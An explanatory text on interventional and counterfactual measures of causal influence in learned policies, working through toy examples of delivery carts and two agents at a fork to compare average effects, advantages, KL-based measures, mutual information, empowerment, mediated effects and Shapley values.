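# Interventional and counterfactual measures of causal influence in learned policies

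## Causal models, interventions and counterfactuals for learned policies

A learned policy is a trained rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Learned policies steer robots, play games and, as language models, operate software. A measure of causal influence quantifies how much changing one thing in or around the policy changes another, such as how much an object in the camera image affects the action, or how much one agent's behaviour affects another's. Every such measure compares what happens with the change to what happens without it. Often a researcher can run both cases, but sometimes only one has happened and the other must be inferred from a model.

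This section takes its terms for decisions from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains policies by trial and error, and its terms for change from causal inference, largely as formulated by the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

### One decision in the terms of reinforcement learning

For example, a delivery cart at a warehouse junction can enter an aisle or wait. A signal light above the junction runs on a timer and is green half the time and red the other half. One time in five, a forklift is standing in the aisle, out of the camera's view. Its presence is independent of the timer.

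The *state* is everything about the warehouse that affects what happens next, including the light and the forklift. The *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the cart, here a camera image that shows the light. The *action* is to go or to wait. The *reward* is a number scoring the result: +1 for passing through a clear aisle, −1 for hitting the forklift, and 0 for waiting, with 2 subtracted for entering on red. One run from start to finish is an *episode*, and the *return* is the sum of its rewards (many authors give later rewards less weight). Training adjusts the network to increase the expected return. Suppose training was imperfect, and the finished policy goes with probability 0.9 on green and 0.1 on red.

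When the policy receives the full state, the process is called a Markov decision process. The cart's process is only partially observed, and policies for such processes usually do better when they remember earlier observations and actions. In a *multi-agent setting*, a second cart with its own policy shares the warehouse. Its movements become part of the state, through which they can affect the first cart's observations and rewards.

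### The same decision as a set of equations

A structural causal model represents each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) defines the model by four components: background variables, whose values come from outside the model; the variables inside it; one function for each inside variable; and a probability distribution over the background variables. The background variables serve as the noise and are the only source of randomness, so once their values are set, the functions determine all the other variables.

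The cart fits this form even though it acts partly at random. Draw a number u evenly between 0 and 1, and let the cart go if u is below 0.9 on green or below 0.1 on red. The rule is now deterministic and u carries the luck. Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, show that this rewriting works for any partially observed decision process. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, write out the whole loop between agent and environment, with one random seed feeding every function:

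- world state = W(previous world state, previous action, seed)
- observation = O(world state, seed)
- memory = M(previous memory, observation, seed)
- action = A(memory, seed)

One decision of the cart can be drawn as a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The state points to the observation, the observation to the network, and the network to the action. The state and action both point to the next state and to the reward. Each variable also has an arrow from its own noise term, such as grain in the image or the draw u in the action. The missing arrows also matter. No arrow leads from the forklift to the action, because the camera cannot show the aisle. No arrow leads from the reward back to the action before it, although during training the reward changes the network and therefore later actions.

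Experiments can test whether a given causal path exists. Déletang and colleagues tested two agents in a T-shaped maze where a cue at the start, grass or sand, showed which end held the reward. One agent had internal memory and the other did not, but both reached the correct end in at least about 98% of runs. The agent without memory had learned to walk along a different wall for each cue, so its position stored the cue. The researchers then pushed each agent to the opposite wall midway through the run. The agent with memory still reached the correct end with probability 0.996. The probability for the agent without memory fell to 0.107 after one cue and 0.004 after the other, which shows that the path from cue to final action ran through its position in the maze.

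The "network" in the middle of the graph can itself be written as a graph. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) uses a small example in which the input determines a first layer of activations (the intermediate numbers that a network computes), the first layer determines a second, and the second determines the output. A fixed input and a fixed intervention always give the same result, so randomness enters only when the researcher samples inputs or interventions. More generally, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a network together with a distribution of inputs is already a structural causal model, with the activations as variables and the computation graph as the causal graph.

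An *intervention* replaces one of the functions and leaves the rest alone. In Pearl's notation, the do-operator, do(action = go) replaces the cart's decision rule with the constant "go". The light still affects the image, and the image still affects the network's output, but that output no longer reaches the wheels. Setting a variable to a constant in this way is a hard intervention, and so is setting a neuron in a network to zero. A soft intervention substitutes a different function, which may still depend on the variable's causes. Replacing a group of units with a simple linear map is soft in this sense, and Buesing and colleagues treat the replacement of one policy by another the same way.

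We can attribute a difference in outcome to the variable we forced only if all the other functions stay as they were. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, call this assumption the principle of independent mechanisms. If the device that forces the cart's wheels also jolts its camera, the experiment has changed two things, and the difference in outcome reflects both.

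### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts causal questions into three kinds:

- Seeing: how probable is Y in the cases where X happened to be x? In symbols, P(Y | X = x).
- Doing: how probable is Y if somebody sets X to x? In symbols, P(Y | do(X = x)).
- Imagining: in this one case X was x and Y came out as it did. What would Y have been with a different X?

Observations alone are generally not enough to determine what an intervention would do, and even a complete set of experiments may not be enough to answer a counterfactual question.

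Kaddour and colleagues use an espresso machine to illustrate the difference between observing a variable and intervening on it. The machine's barometer reading predicts the boiler pressure well, but breaking the barometer and forcing its needle to zero does not change the pressure.

The gap can also reverse a ranking. In a toy clinic from Bareinboim and colleagues, patients' age, U, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Physicians give treatment 0 to patients with U of at least 0.8 and treatment 1 to everybody else. Patients recover if U is below 0.4 under treatment 0, or below 0.4 − Δ under treatment 1, so treatment 0 is better for any positive Δ. With Δ = 0.1, the records show no recoveries on treatment 0, because all of those patients have U of at least 0.8, and a 37.5% recovery rate on treatment 1. If the whole population received the same treatment, 40% would recover under treatment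 0 and 30% under treatment 1. More records of the same sort would make the estimated recovery rates more precise without correcting the ranking.

Age here is a *confounder*, a common cause of two variables. A confounder can make the variables vary together when neither affects the other, or distort the effect that one has on the other. A model of an environment learned from someone else's decisions can be confounded in the same way. Bareinboim and colleagues also describe a store where an unrecorded operating error affects both the manager's restocking decision and the next day's stock. In the manager's records, an empty store that receives no goods is full the next day with probability 0.1. If the same decision is imposed regardless of the error, the probability is 0.82. A planning program that took its transition probabilities from the records would therefore mispredict the effects of its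 own decisions.

### Two carts and a hidden light

A second cart at the junction runs the same policy with its own random draws and cannot see the first cart. The researcher's log records which carts moved but not the colour of the light. Each cart goes half the time. Both go with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 on green and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 on red, which averages to 0.41. When the first cart goes, the second therefore also goes 0.41 / 0.5 = 82% of the time. If somebody takes the controls of the first cart, the second still follows the light and its own draws, and goes half the time.

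| Probability that the second cart goes | First cart goes | First cart waits |
|---|---|---|
| In the log | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| When somebody forces the first cart | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first cart has no causal effect on the second, although someone reading the log would guess that the carts were coordinating or that one was following the other. If the log had included the light, the researcher could have found this without intervening. The second cart goes 90% of the time on green and 10% on red, whatever the first cart does, and averaging those two figures by how often each light occurs gives 0.50 again. An argument that the data and the stated assumptions determine the value of a causal quantity is called *identification*. The argument fails here when the log omits the light, and more data of the same kind would not fix this.

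Déletang and colleagues tested a pair of agents, one of which led the other. A blue and a red agent step left or right at the same moment. The leader picks a direction at random, and the imitator copies it except for a random action 10% of the time. Starting from even odds, observation left the probability that blue was the leader at 0.500. When the researchers forced red to go left, that probability rose to 0.823 if blue went right and fell to 0.361 if blue also went left. The second result is weaker evidence because a leading blue agent would have gone left half the time anyway.

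The test considered only two hypotheses, that blue leads or that red leads. If both agents had been following a hidden light, forcing red would have left blue moving at even odds, as if blue led. Over repeated trials, the calculation would have converged on blue as the leader. Also forcing blue and watching red would tell the two situations apart.

Confounding can also occur among the inputs of a single policy. In another T-shaped maze, Déletang and colleagues trained agent A on episodes where the type of floor always matched the side of the reward pill, and agent B on all four combinations of floor and side. In mazes where the two matched, both agents went left for a pill on the left with probability 0.996. When the researchers moved the pill independently of the floor, A's probability dropped to 0.536, close to chance, while B's stayed at 0.996. When they set the floor instead, it almost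 completely determined A's choice (0.996 and 0.987 for the two floors) but left B near chance (0.515 and 0.497).

Adjusting for the floor, as one could for the light, would not have worked on the original episodes. One of the two floors never appears there with the pill on the left, so there is no behaviour to average for that combination. These episodes lack *overlap*, which requires every value being compared to have a real chance of occurring in each relevant situation, so the researchers had to create the missing cases.

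### KL divergence and mutual information

Many influence measures compare whole distributions of actions, often using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence or mutual information. The KL divergence of a distribution P from a distribution Q is D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)), summed over the possible values x. It is zero only when P and Q are identical, and with base-2 logarithms it is measured in bits. For example, let P be the second cart's behaviour in the log when the first cart goes, 0.82 for going and 0.18 for waiting, and let Q be its overall behaviour, 0.5 for each. Then D(P‖Q) = 0.82 × log₂(1.64) + 0.18 × log₂(0.36) = 0.585 − 0.265 = 0.32 bits. Reversing the order gives a different value, D(Q‖P) = 0.38 bits. *Mutual information* is the average of D(P‖Q) over the values of the other variable, in this case whether the first cart goes or waits. Both cases give 0.32 bits, so the mutual information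 between the carts is also 0.32 bits, compared with 1 bit if they always agreed. Mutual information is symmetric, so it is the same whichever cart is taken first. If the first cart is instead controlled from outside, P and Q are both 0.5 and 0.5, and the mutual information is zero.

Neither formula is causal in itself, and the result measures causal influence only if the probabilities come from interventions. Kaddour and colleagues describe one causal use by Janzing and co-workers, who checked several information measures against a list of requirements and chose KL divergence. Their measure, one of several effect measures, compares a variable's distribution given all its direct causes with its distribution after one incoming arrow is removed.

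### The three steps of a counterfactual

Suppose the light was green one morning but the cart waited, as it does one time in ten, and we want to know whether going would have been better. The interventional answer is an average over all such mornings: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. The counterfactual answer concerns that particular morning, about which the log may contain evidence. Say a forklift in the aisle drives out past a waiting cart half the time.

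The procedure has three steps, which Kaddour and colleagues list by the names Pearl gave them. *Abduction* infers the noise from what happened. *Action* replaces the equation for the cause. *Prediction* runs the altered model with the inferred noise.

If the log shows a forklift driving out, we can infer by abduction that the aisle was occupied. Setting the action to "go" and running the equations then gives a collision and a reward of −1. If nothing drove out, the aisle was probably clear. The chance that a forklift was there but stayed put is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, against 0.8 for a clear aisle, so the probability of an occupied aisle falls from 0.2 to 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11. The expected reward for going is then 0.89 − 0.11 = 0.78.

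The weighted average of the two counterfactual answers is the interventional answer. A forklift drives out on 10% of such mornings, and 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 0.78 is about 0.6. Buesing and colleagues prove in general that counterfactual answers, averaged over the observations that the model itself would produce, equal the effect of the intervention. The effect of the intervention does not determine the counterfactual answers, since many different sets of answers have the same average.

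Their example is Alice, who chose between two job offers and now regrets her choice. She has since learned a lot about the company she joined and heard about the other from a friend. She can infer what both companies were like all along, hold that fixed, and imagine having signed the other contract. She couldn't do this with only a table of how satisfied people are after each choice, because the table doesn't represent the conditions that stay the same whichever job she takes.

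A researcher with a simulator can often skip the inference by restoring the saved moment, including the random seed, and running it forward with the change. Déletang and colleagues also tried a case without that option. They watched an unknown agent take a red pill after one of two gates had opened and asked which pill it would have taken had the other gate opened. They trained two reference agents, one on red pills and one on green, and assigned the two types equal prior probability. The observation raised the probability of the red type to 0.996, and the counterfactual answer was red again with probability 0.992. That figure matches 0.996 squared to three decimal places, as expected if the agent's type carries over from the observed episode and the small remaining randomness is new. This is a looser notion of "the same case" than the full procedure requires. The answer also depends entirely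 on the reference agents. Déletang and colleagues write that without a suitable population for comparison there can be no meaningful counterfactual claim about a single trace, and no observation can check the claim afterwards.

### What an experimenter can reach

Intervening on a policy network is easier than intervening on the systems most causal sciences study. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (Olah, 2021) compares research on artificial neural networks with neuroscience. Olah notes that he can record every neuron on as many inputs as he likes, read all the connection weights, and return later to the same neurons in the same condition. He can also silence neurons, set them to chosen values, or edit individual weights, and other researchers can repeat the experiments on an identical copy. In one of his examples, Hilton and co-workers removed certain features from a game-playing policy,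 which blinded the agent to one kind of enemy but left its other skills intact.

Researchers can measure causal influence in a network without estimating its internal equations. They can feed the same input to two copies, alter one, and subtract one output from the other. The explanation for a behaviour may still be hard to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points to overdetermination, where several separate pathways are each enough to produce a behaviour. Removing one may then change nothing, and several incompatible accounts can fit the same network equally well.

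Analysts usually have much less access to what lies outside the network. Déletang and colleagues note that simulation fails when no realistic simulator exists, as for an agent acting in the physical world, or when the simulator's owner restricts its use. Access to other agents may be restricted in the same way, or those agents may be people. Training data pose a different difficulty. Moving the pill showed that agent A did not follow it, but an analyst who never thought of the floor would still not know what A did follow. Déletang and colleagues expect finding that out to be much harder than spotting the problem. To learn what the data caused, one has to train again on different data, as they in effect did with agent B, and this takes far more compute for a large model than for an agent in a small maze.

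Easy access also lets researchers set values that ordinary operation would never produce. Déletang and colleagues trained one agent in a room where the reward was always in the southern part. The agent collected the reward with probability 0.965 on familiar layouts, but only 0.230 when the reward was in the north. Both numbers are correct, but the second describes the policy *off-distribution*, in a situation unlike those in its training. Forcing an activation inside a network can likewise give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training, and this is harder to notice because the researcher has no picture of a room to inspect.

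## Choosing which causal effect to measure

Two researchers can run the same experiment on the same policy and report very different amounts of influence because they measured different effects. Statisticians call the quantity an estimate is meant to approximate the *estimand*. No single estimand suits every purpose. Sprenger (2016), in *Foundations for a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength*, argues that no measure of causal strength can satisfy all the constraints that seem natural.

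### Two agents at a fork

Agent K comes to a fork and goes left with probability 0.9. Agent J sees which way K went, then goes left with probability 0.8 if K went left and 0.2 if K went right. The outcome, Y, is 1 if J goes left and 0 if J goes right. Nothing else affects both agents, so J responds the same way whether K chose its move or somebody forced it.

Five choices determine what we measure:

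- The cause. This is K's move at the fork, but it could be a message from K or K's whole policy.
- The outcome. This is J's next move, but it could be J's position ten steps later or the return of the episode.
- The reference action, which is the alternative, or mix of alternatives, with which we compare K's move.
- What we hold fixed, such as the state, J's policy, or some variable between the cause and the outcome.
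- The number that summarises the difference, such as a difference in averages or a KL divergence.

J's two probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, describe the whole mechanism. The measured influence of K on J ranges from 0.010 to 0.637, depending on the choices above.

### The average effect and the effect in one state

The most familiar measure is the average effect of an action a compared with a reference action a′:

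average effect = E[Y | do(A = a)] − E[Y | do(A = a′)]

E is the expected value. The effect of left versus right is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so forcing K left rather than right raises J's chance of going left by 60 percentage points. The effect is in the units of the outcome and doesn't depend on how often K goes left.

The effect in one state s is the same difference with the state given:

effect in s = E[Y | do(A = a), s] − E[Y | do(A = a′), s]

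Effects in opposite directions can cancel when averaged over states. Suppose the agents play two equally common kinds of round. In meeting rounds, J follows K with the probabilities above. In searching rounds, J avoids K, going left with probability 0.2 if K went left and 0.8 if K went right. The effect of K going left on the probability that J goes left is +0.6 in meeting rounds and −0.6 in searching rounds, so the average effect is zero even though K influences J in every round. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) makes the same objection to averaging with an extreme case, in which a second random variable determines whether the outcome copies the cause or reverses it.

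Averaging also requires a weight for each state. The usual weight is how often the trained policy reaches that state, but another policy might reach quite different states.

The description of the state has to include any confounders of the two agents' moves. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou et al., 2018) holds fixed both J's view of the environment and J's memory, since the memory carries traces of earlier steps. If we want to measure the whole effect, it would be a mistake to hold fixed something that K's move changes, because this blocks part of the effect.

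A difference in averages also misses changes in spread. If one of K's moves always gives J a reward of 1 and the other gives J 0 or 2 with equal probability, the average effect on J's reward is zero. The average effect is enough for choosing the move with the higher expected reward, but not for finding out whether J's reward depends on K at all.

### The reference action

The figure of 0.6 compares left with right, K's only two actions. Suppose K could also wait, and J goes left with probability 0.8 after seeing K wait. Left then has an effect of 0.6 compared with right and no effect compared with waiting. To compare going left with not going left, we have to specify how often K would instead wait and how often it would go right. *Causal Geometry* (2020) describes two ways to measure an action's effect, by comparing it with not taking the action or with the average over all the interventions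 under consideration.

In reinforcement learning the usual reference is the policy's own mix of actions. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The value, V(s), is the expected return when the policy also chooses the first action. The *advantage* is the difference between them:

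A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) = Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a)

If we treat Y as the return, V = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The advantage of left is 0.8 − 0.74 = 0.06, and the advantage of right is 0.2 − 0.74 = −0.54. The advantage of left is only a tenth of the average effect because V already gives left 90% of the weight. Subtracting the advantage of right from that of left gives 0.6 again.

The advantage measures how much better an action is than what the policy would ordinarily do, which is useful for deciding whether to make the action more or less likely. But it is a misleading measure of an action's importance. If a policy always makes the right move at a dangerous junction, that move has an advantage of zero, however bad the alternatives are. Averaging advantages over a log doesn't show how influential the agent is either, because the average under the policy is always zero (here, 0.9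 × 0.06 − 0.1 × 0.54 = 0).

*Direct Advantage Estimation* (Pan, Gürtler and colleagues, 2021) interprets the advantage as a causal effect of the action. *Skill or Luck?* (2024) adds that, under mild assumptions, the advantage is more stable than the Q-value when the policy varies. At the fork alone, K's habits change the advantage but not the Q-values, so the benefit appears only in longer episodes. Suppose K later makes a decision that adds the same amount to the return whether K went left or right at the fork. Improving that decision raises the Q-values of left and right equally, and subtracting V cancels the increase, so the advantages at the fork stay the same.

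Advantages can also split the result of a single episode into parts. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an extension by Pan and Schölkopf that treats chance in the environment as the actions of an imaginary agent, nature, with its own advantage. From K's side, J's random draw is part of nature. If K goes left and J follows, the outcome of 1 is the expected 0.74 plus 0.06 for K's move and 0.20 for luck. If J goes right instead, K's move still contributes 0.06, but luck contributes −0.80.

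### The KL measure for one action

We can compare whole distributions instead of averages. Schamberg, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, define the specific total effect of an action as the KL divergence between the outcome's distribution when somebody forces that action and its distribution when the action varies as usual:

KL effect of a = D( P(Y | do(A = a)) ‖ Σ π(a′) P(Y | do(A = a′)) )

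The figures for K and J use natural logarithms, which give the result in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). J usually goes left with probability 0.74, so the two actions score as follows:

- left: 0.8 ln(0.8/0.74) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.26) = 0.010 nats
- right: 0.2 ln(0.2/0.74) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.26) = 0.637 nats

The rare action scores over sixty times as much as the common one because forcing K left hardly changes what J would have done anyway, while forcing K right makes J go mostly right instead of mostly left. Schamberg and colleagues describe the measure as showing how much an intervention changes the course of nature. Jaques and colleagues use the same comparison to reward agents for influencing one another.

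KL divergence has no sign. If J avoided K instead of following it, with the two probabilities swapped, both scores would stay the same, even though K going left would now make J less likely to go left. Multiplying every reward by 100 also leaves the KL divergence unchanged, although it multiplies the average effect and the advantage by 100. A high score therefore doesn't show whether the influence was helpful or important.

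The reference distribution is J's average behaviour, 0.74 here, taken over what J does after seeing each of K's moves. Jaques and colleagues describe it as what J's policy would be if it did not consider K. But a J that could not see K might behave quite differently, and we would have to block J's view of K to find out.

An alternative measure, how much the action reduces the entropy of the outcome, can miss a large effect. In an example from Schamberg and colleagues, a cause that occurs one time in seven raises the probability of an outcome from 0.1 to 0.8. The outcome's overall probability is 0.2, which gives the same entropy as 0.8, so the reduction in entropy is zero even though the KL divergence is 1.2 bits.

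The answer also depends on whether the reference policy takes account of what the agent has just seen. Schamberg and colleagues analyse a chain in which X passes a binary message to Z, and Z passes it to Y. Z and Y each flip the message they receive with a small probability. They measure Z's influence on Y by comparing what Z sent with what Z would usually send after receiving that message from X. If the chance of flipping is 10%, their formulas give 0.025 nats when Z passes the message on correctly and 1.24 nats when Z flips it. Z therefore gets almost no credit for passing the message on correctly, because the message came from X. This measure seems right for finding where a message originated, but it would be a poor way to decide whether the chain needs Z.

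### Mutual information

The KL measure scores one action, and its average over K's actions is the mutual information between K's move and the outcome:

I(A; Y) = Σ π(a) × (KL effect of a)

Under K's own policy, the average is 0.9 × 0.010 + 0.1 × 0.637 = 0.073 nats. Schamberg and colleagues prove that this average equals *information flow*, an earlier measure by Ay and Polani, which is the mutual information computed from interventional probabilities.

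Mutual information under the agent's own policy measures how much the agent's choices, at the frequencies it actually makes them, affect the outcome. It cannot exceed the entropy of those choices. K's choices have an entropy of 0.325 nats, so K would score only 0.325 nats even if J copied it perfectly. If K always went left, the score would be zero, even though J would still respond to a move to the right as before. An agent's measured influence can therefore fall during training as its policy becomes more predictable, even if others respond to it in the same way.

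Schamberg and colleagues illustrate the same point with a lottery. Winning has a large average effect on how much a person spends. But so few people win that the mutual information between winning and spending, which measures the lottery's effect across the whole population, is close to zero.

We can remove the dependence on K's habits by having the experimenter choose K's actions with equal probability. J then goes left half the time overall. Each action scores 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.193 nats, so the average is also 0.193 nats. Researchers who study complex systems call this average *effective information*. According to *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026), it depends only on the causal mechanism. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) gives the usual reason for choosing equal probabilities, which is that this choice requires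 the fewest assumptions when we know nothing about the input.

Even with equal probabilities, the measured influence depends on how we list the actions. Suppose the programmer splits left into "left with the first wheel forward" and "left with the second wheel forward", and J cannot tell them apart. If the three actions are equally likely, K goes left two times in three, and the mutual information drops to 0.173 nats, although J has not changed. Uniform interventions can also give a lot of weight to actions that the trained policy would never take, and J's response to them may be a poor guide to ordinary operation.

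The choice of distribution can change a qualitative conclusion. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) examines whether a coarse description of a system can score higher on causation than a detailed one. It could under every combination of measure and intervention distribution tested except mutual information averaged over the frequencies that occur in observation, the same weighting that gives K and J 0.073.

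The distribution affects the size of the mutual information much more than whether it is zero. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2023) states a lemma that a test for influence under one policy also holds under others, provided each policy gives every action a nonzero probability. For K and J, the own-policy and uniform figures differ by a factor of nearly three, but both correctly show that K influences J.

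Mutual information can also show where an agent has influence. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, compute it separately for each state, because a robot can usually affect an object only in some states, such as when its arm is close enough to touch it. At the fork, this gives 0.073 nats in each of the two kinds of round, whereas pooling the rounds first gives zero. For continuous outcomes such as an object's position, *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2024) describes training a network to predict a bell-shaped distribution over the next position for each action. Averaging these distributions over actions sampled from the policy gives the reference.

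Du and colleagues go further and argue that influence is a property of the situation, not of the action chosen. If two robots are close together, we need to know what the first one does to predict what the second will do, whichever action the first takes, so they count every available action as a cause. For K and J, that supports giving the fork a single score. The separate scores of 0.010 and 0.637 are still meaningful because they compare each action with K's usual behaviour. They are better for finding the moments when K's choice made an unusual difference, while the single score is better for finding situations where K can influence J.

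### Channel capacity and empowerment

Instead of choosing a distribution of actions, we can look for the one that gives the highest mutual information. The maximum is the *channel capacity*, a term from the theory of communication:

C = max over p(a) of I(A; Y)

For K and J the capacity is 0.193 nats, the same as under uniform interventions, because J's responses to left and right are mirror images and equal probabilities are therefore optimal. Splitting left into two indistinguishable actions lowers the uniform figure to 0.173 nats but leaves the capacity at 0.193, since the two versions can still be given a combined probability of one half.

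Janzing and colleagues call mutual information a measure of factual influence and capacity a measure of potential influence. They prefer mutual information for describing causal strength, partly because capacity can depend on actions that rarely or never occur in the data. In a log of a thousand of K's moves, for example, only about a hundred will be to the right, but the capacity depends on those hundred as heavily as on the other nine hundred.

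Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, used capacity to measure how much control an agent has. They define *empowerment* as the capacity of the channel from an agent's next n actions to what its sensors read afterwards:

empowerment = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; sensor reading after n steps)

Klyubin and colleagues consider a person turning the page of a book with either hand. If the sensor detects only which page is open at the end, the two actions have the same result, so having both adds nothing to the person's empowerment. If the sensor also detects hand movement, the actions count as different. Similarly, K's empowerment would include its effect on J only if K could sense some result of J's move.

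They also argue that capacity is causal while mutual information is not, because capacity is asymmetric and requires complete control over the input. The argument holds only if the probabilities come from interventions. The capacity computed from the log of the two carts that followed a hidden light would be 0.32 bits, although neither cart affects the other.

A high capacity also doesn't mean that the agent uses its influence. *Empowerment* (2013), a later introduction to the subject, points out that even an agent seeking empowerment doesn't follow the action distribution that achieves the maximum. The agent moves to places where it could affect a great deal, but it may never do so. If K always went left, its capacity would still be 0.193, but its mutual information would be zero.

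In the original definition of empowerment, the agent commits to all n actions in advance. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a closed-loop version, in which a person assisted by a robot can respond to what happens along the way. It calculates the person's empowerment for a given robot policy. Empowerment is harder to calculate with several agents because each agent's channel depends on what the others do. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the single-agent formulation does not extend directly to this case. We can calculate empowerment for K alone by holding J's policy fixed, but the result then applies only to that policy.

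### Total, direct and mediated effects

K's move affects the outcome at the fork only through J. In other settings, a cause also affects the outcome directly. A standard example is a birth-control pill suspected of causing blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancy, and pregnancy makes clots more likely, so the two effects work in opposite directions and could cancel out.

The *total effect* includes every route from the action to the outcome. The *direct effect* bypasses a given intermediate variable, the mediator, and the *mediated* or indirect effect passes through it. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines them as follows, where a is the action, a* the reference action, Z the mediator, and Z(a) the value that Z takes after action a. Y(a, z) is the outcome when we set the action to a and the mediator to z.

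- Total effect: E[Y(a, Z(a))] − E[Y(a*, Z(a*))]
- Controlled direct effect at z: E[Y(a, z)] − E[Y(a*, z)]
- Natural direct effect: E[Y(a, Z(a*))] − E[Y(a*, Z(a*))]
- Natural indirect effect: E[Y(a*, Z(a))] − E[Y(a*, Z(a*))]

At the fork, Z is J's move. Both direct effects are zero, and the total and indirect effects are both 0.6. Now suppose the left path leads to a door that opens only if both agents push it, and let Y be 1 if the door opens. J responds to K as before, and right is the reference action.

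The total effect of K going left is 0.8, the chance that J follows. The controlled direct effect is 1 if we force J left and 0 if we force J right. The natural direct effect is 0.2, the chance that the door opens when K goes left but J moves as it would have if K had gone right. The natural indirect effect is 0, because the door stays shut when K goes right and J moves as it would have if K had gone left.

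The natural effects add up to 0.2, leaving 0.6 of the total effect unaccounted for. This remaining 0.6 arises only when K pushes the door and J also responds to K having gone left. Pearl shows that the natural effects add up to the total effect in linear models, where causes make separate contributions, but not in general.

*Challenges in Statistics* (2025) makes the direct and indirect effects add up to the total by measuring the direct effect with the mediator at its value under the new action. The direct effect at the door is then 0.8 and the indirect effect is 0. Measuring the direct effect with J responding to right, and then the indirect effect with K already at the door, gives 0.2 and 0.6. Both splits sum to 0.8, but the first attributes all of it to K's own push and the second attributes most of it to K's influence on J. Researchers who report that "75% of the effect passes through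 the other agent" therefore need to say which route they switched first.

Controlled and natural direct effects suit different decisions. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect on this patient is zero, because it is measured with aspirin kept at the untreated level, which is none. Giving everyone aspirin would reveal a controlled direct effect. The controlled effect is useful for deciding whether to prescribe aspirin, and the natural effect for deciding whether to block the drug's influence on aspirin use.

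Natural effects are harder to establish from data because they combine one action with the mediator's response to another. Pearl explains that in medicine we would need to test the same patient both with and without treatment, which is rarely possible. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that natural effects require an assumption about independence between the two hypothetical situations, which the controlled direct effect does not. However, the controlled direct effect has no indirect counterpart.

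For software agents, an experimenter can often create the combination directly. To measure the natural direct effect at the door, the experimenter sends K left and shows J a recording of K going right. This works only if nothing else reveals K's real position to J, and if J responds to the recording as it would to K actually going right.

Schamberg and colleagues also define KL versions of the direct and indirect effects, which don't generally add up to the total effect either. A KL divergence cannot be negative, so direct and indirect effects that act in opposite directions can both be large while the total effect is zero.

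### Dividing an effect among several causes

The *Shapley value* is one way to resolve the dependence on order. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation among the players of a game. For causes, start with all of them at their reference values and switch them to their actual values one at a time. The Shapley value of a cause is the change in the outcome when we switch that cause, averaged over every possible order:

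φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of causes, S runs over all sets of causes that exclude i, and |S| is the number of causes in S. The function v(S) is the expected outcome when the causes in S have their actual values and the others have their reference values. The factorial factor is the fraction of orderings of the causes in which exactly those in S come before i.

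K affects the door by two routes, its own push and its influence on J. Switching the push first adds 0.2, and switching it second adds 0.8, so its share is the average, (0.2 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.5. Switching the influence on J adds 0 if done first and 0.6 if done second, so its share is (0 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.3. The two shares add up to the total effect of 0.8.

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one with these four properties: the shares add up to the whole, interchangeable causes get equal shares, a cause that never changes the outcome gets nothing, and the shares for a sum of two outcomes are the sums of the separate shares. Researchers use the rule to assign shares to the inputs of a policy and to the steps of a language-model agent's run.

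The result still depends on v. Suppose both agents went left and the door opened, and we divide the credit between them, with right as the reference action for each. If we hold J at right when we switch only K to left, each agent gets 0.5, because neither agent's push opens the door alone. If we let J respond to K as it usually does, switching only K opens the door with probability 0.8, so K's share rises to (0.8 + 1) / 2 = 0.9 and J's falls to 0.1. The first calculation credits the agents for pushing, while the second also credits K for influencing J.

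Equal shares can also hide how the causes combine. If either agent could open the door alone, each would again get 0.5. Stopping one agent would then change nothing, whereas it would keep the heavy door shut. Someone deciding which agent to stop should therefore look at the individual interventions. The number of combinations also doubles with each additional cause and passes a million at twenty, so researchers usually estimate the average from a sample of orders.

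KL scores for the individual arrows of a causal graph cannot replace these shares. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) distinguishes the strength of an arrow from a contribution to the outcome, and points out that Janzing and colleagues did not intend their measure of arrow strength to quantify contributions.

### From question to measure

| Question | Measure | Result for K and J |
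|---|---|---|
| How much would J's chance of going left change if K went left instead of right? | Average effect | 0.6 |
| How much would it change in this kind of round? | Effect in one state | +0.6 when J follows K, −0.6 when J avoids K |
| How much better is this move than what K usually does? | Advantage | 0.06 for left, −0.54 for right |
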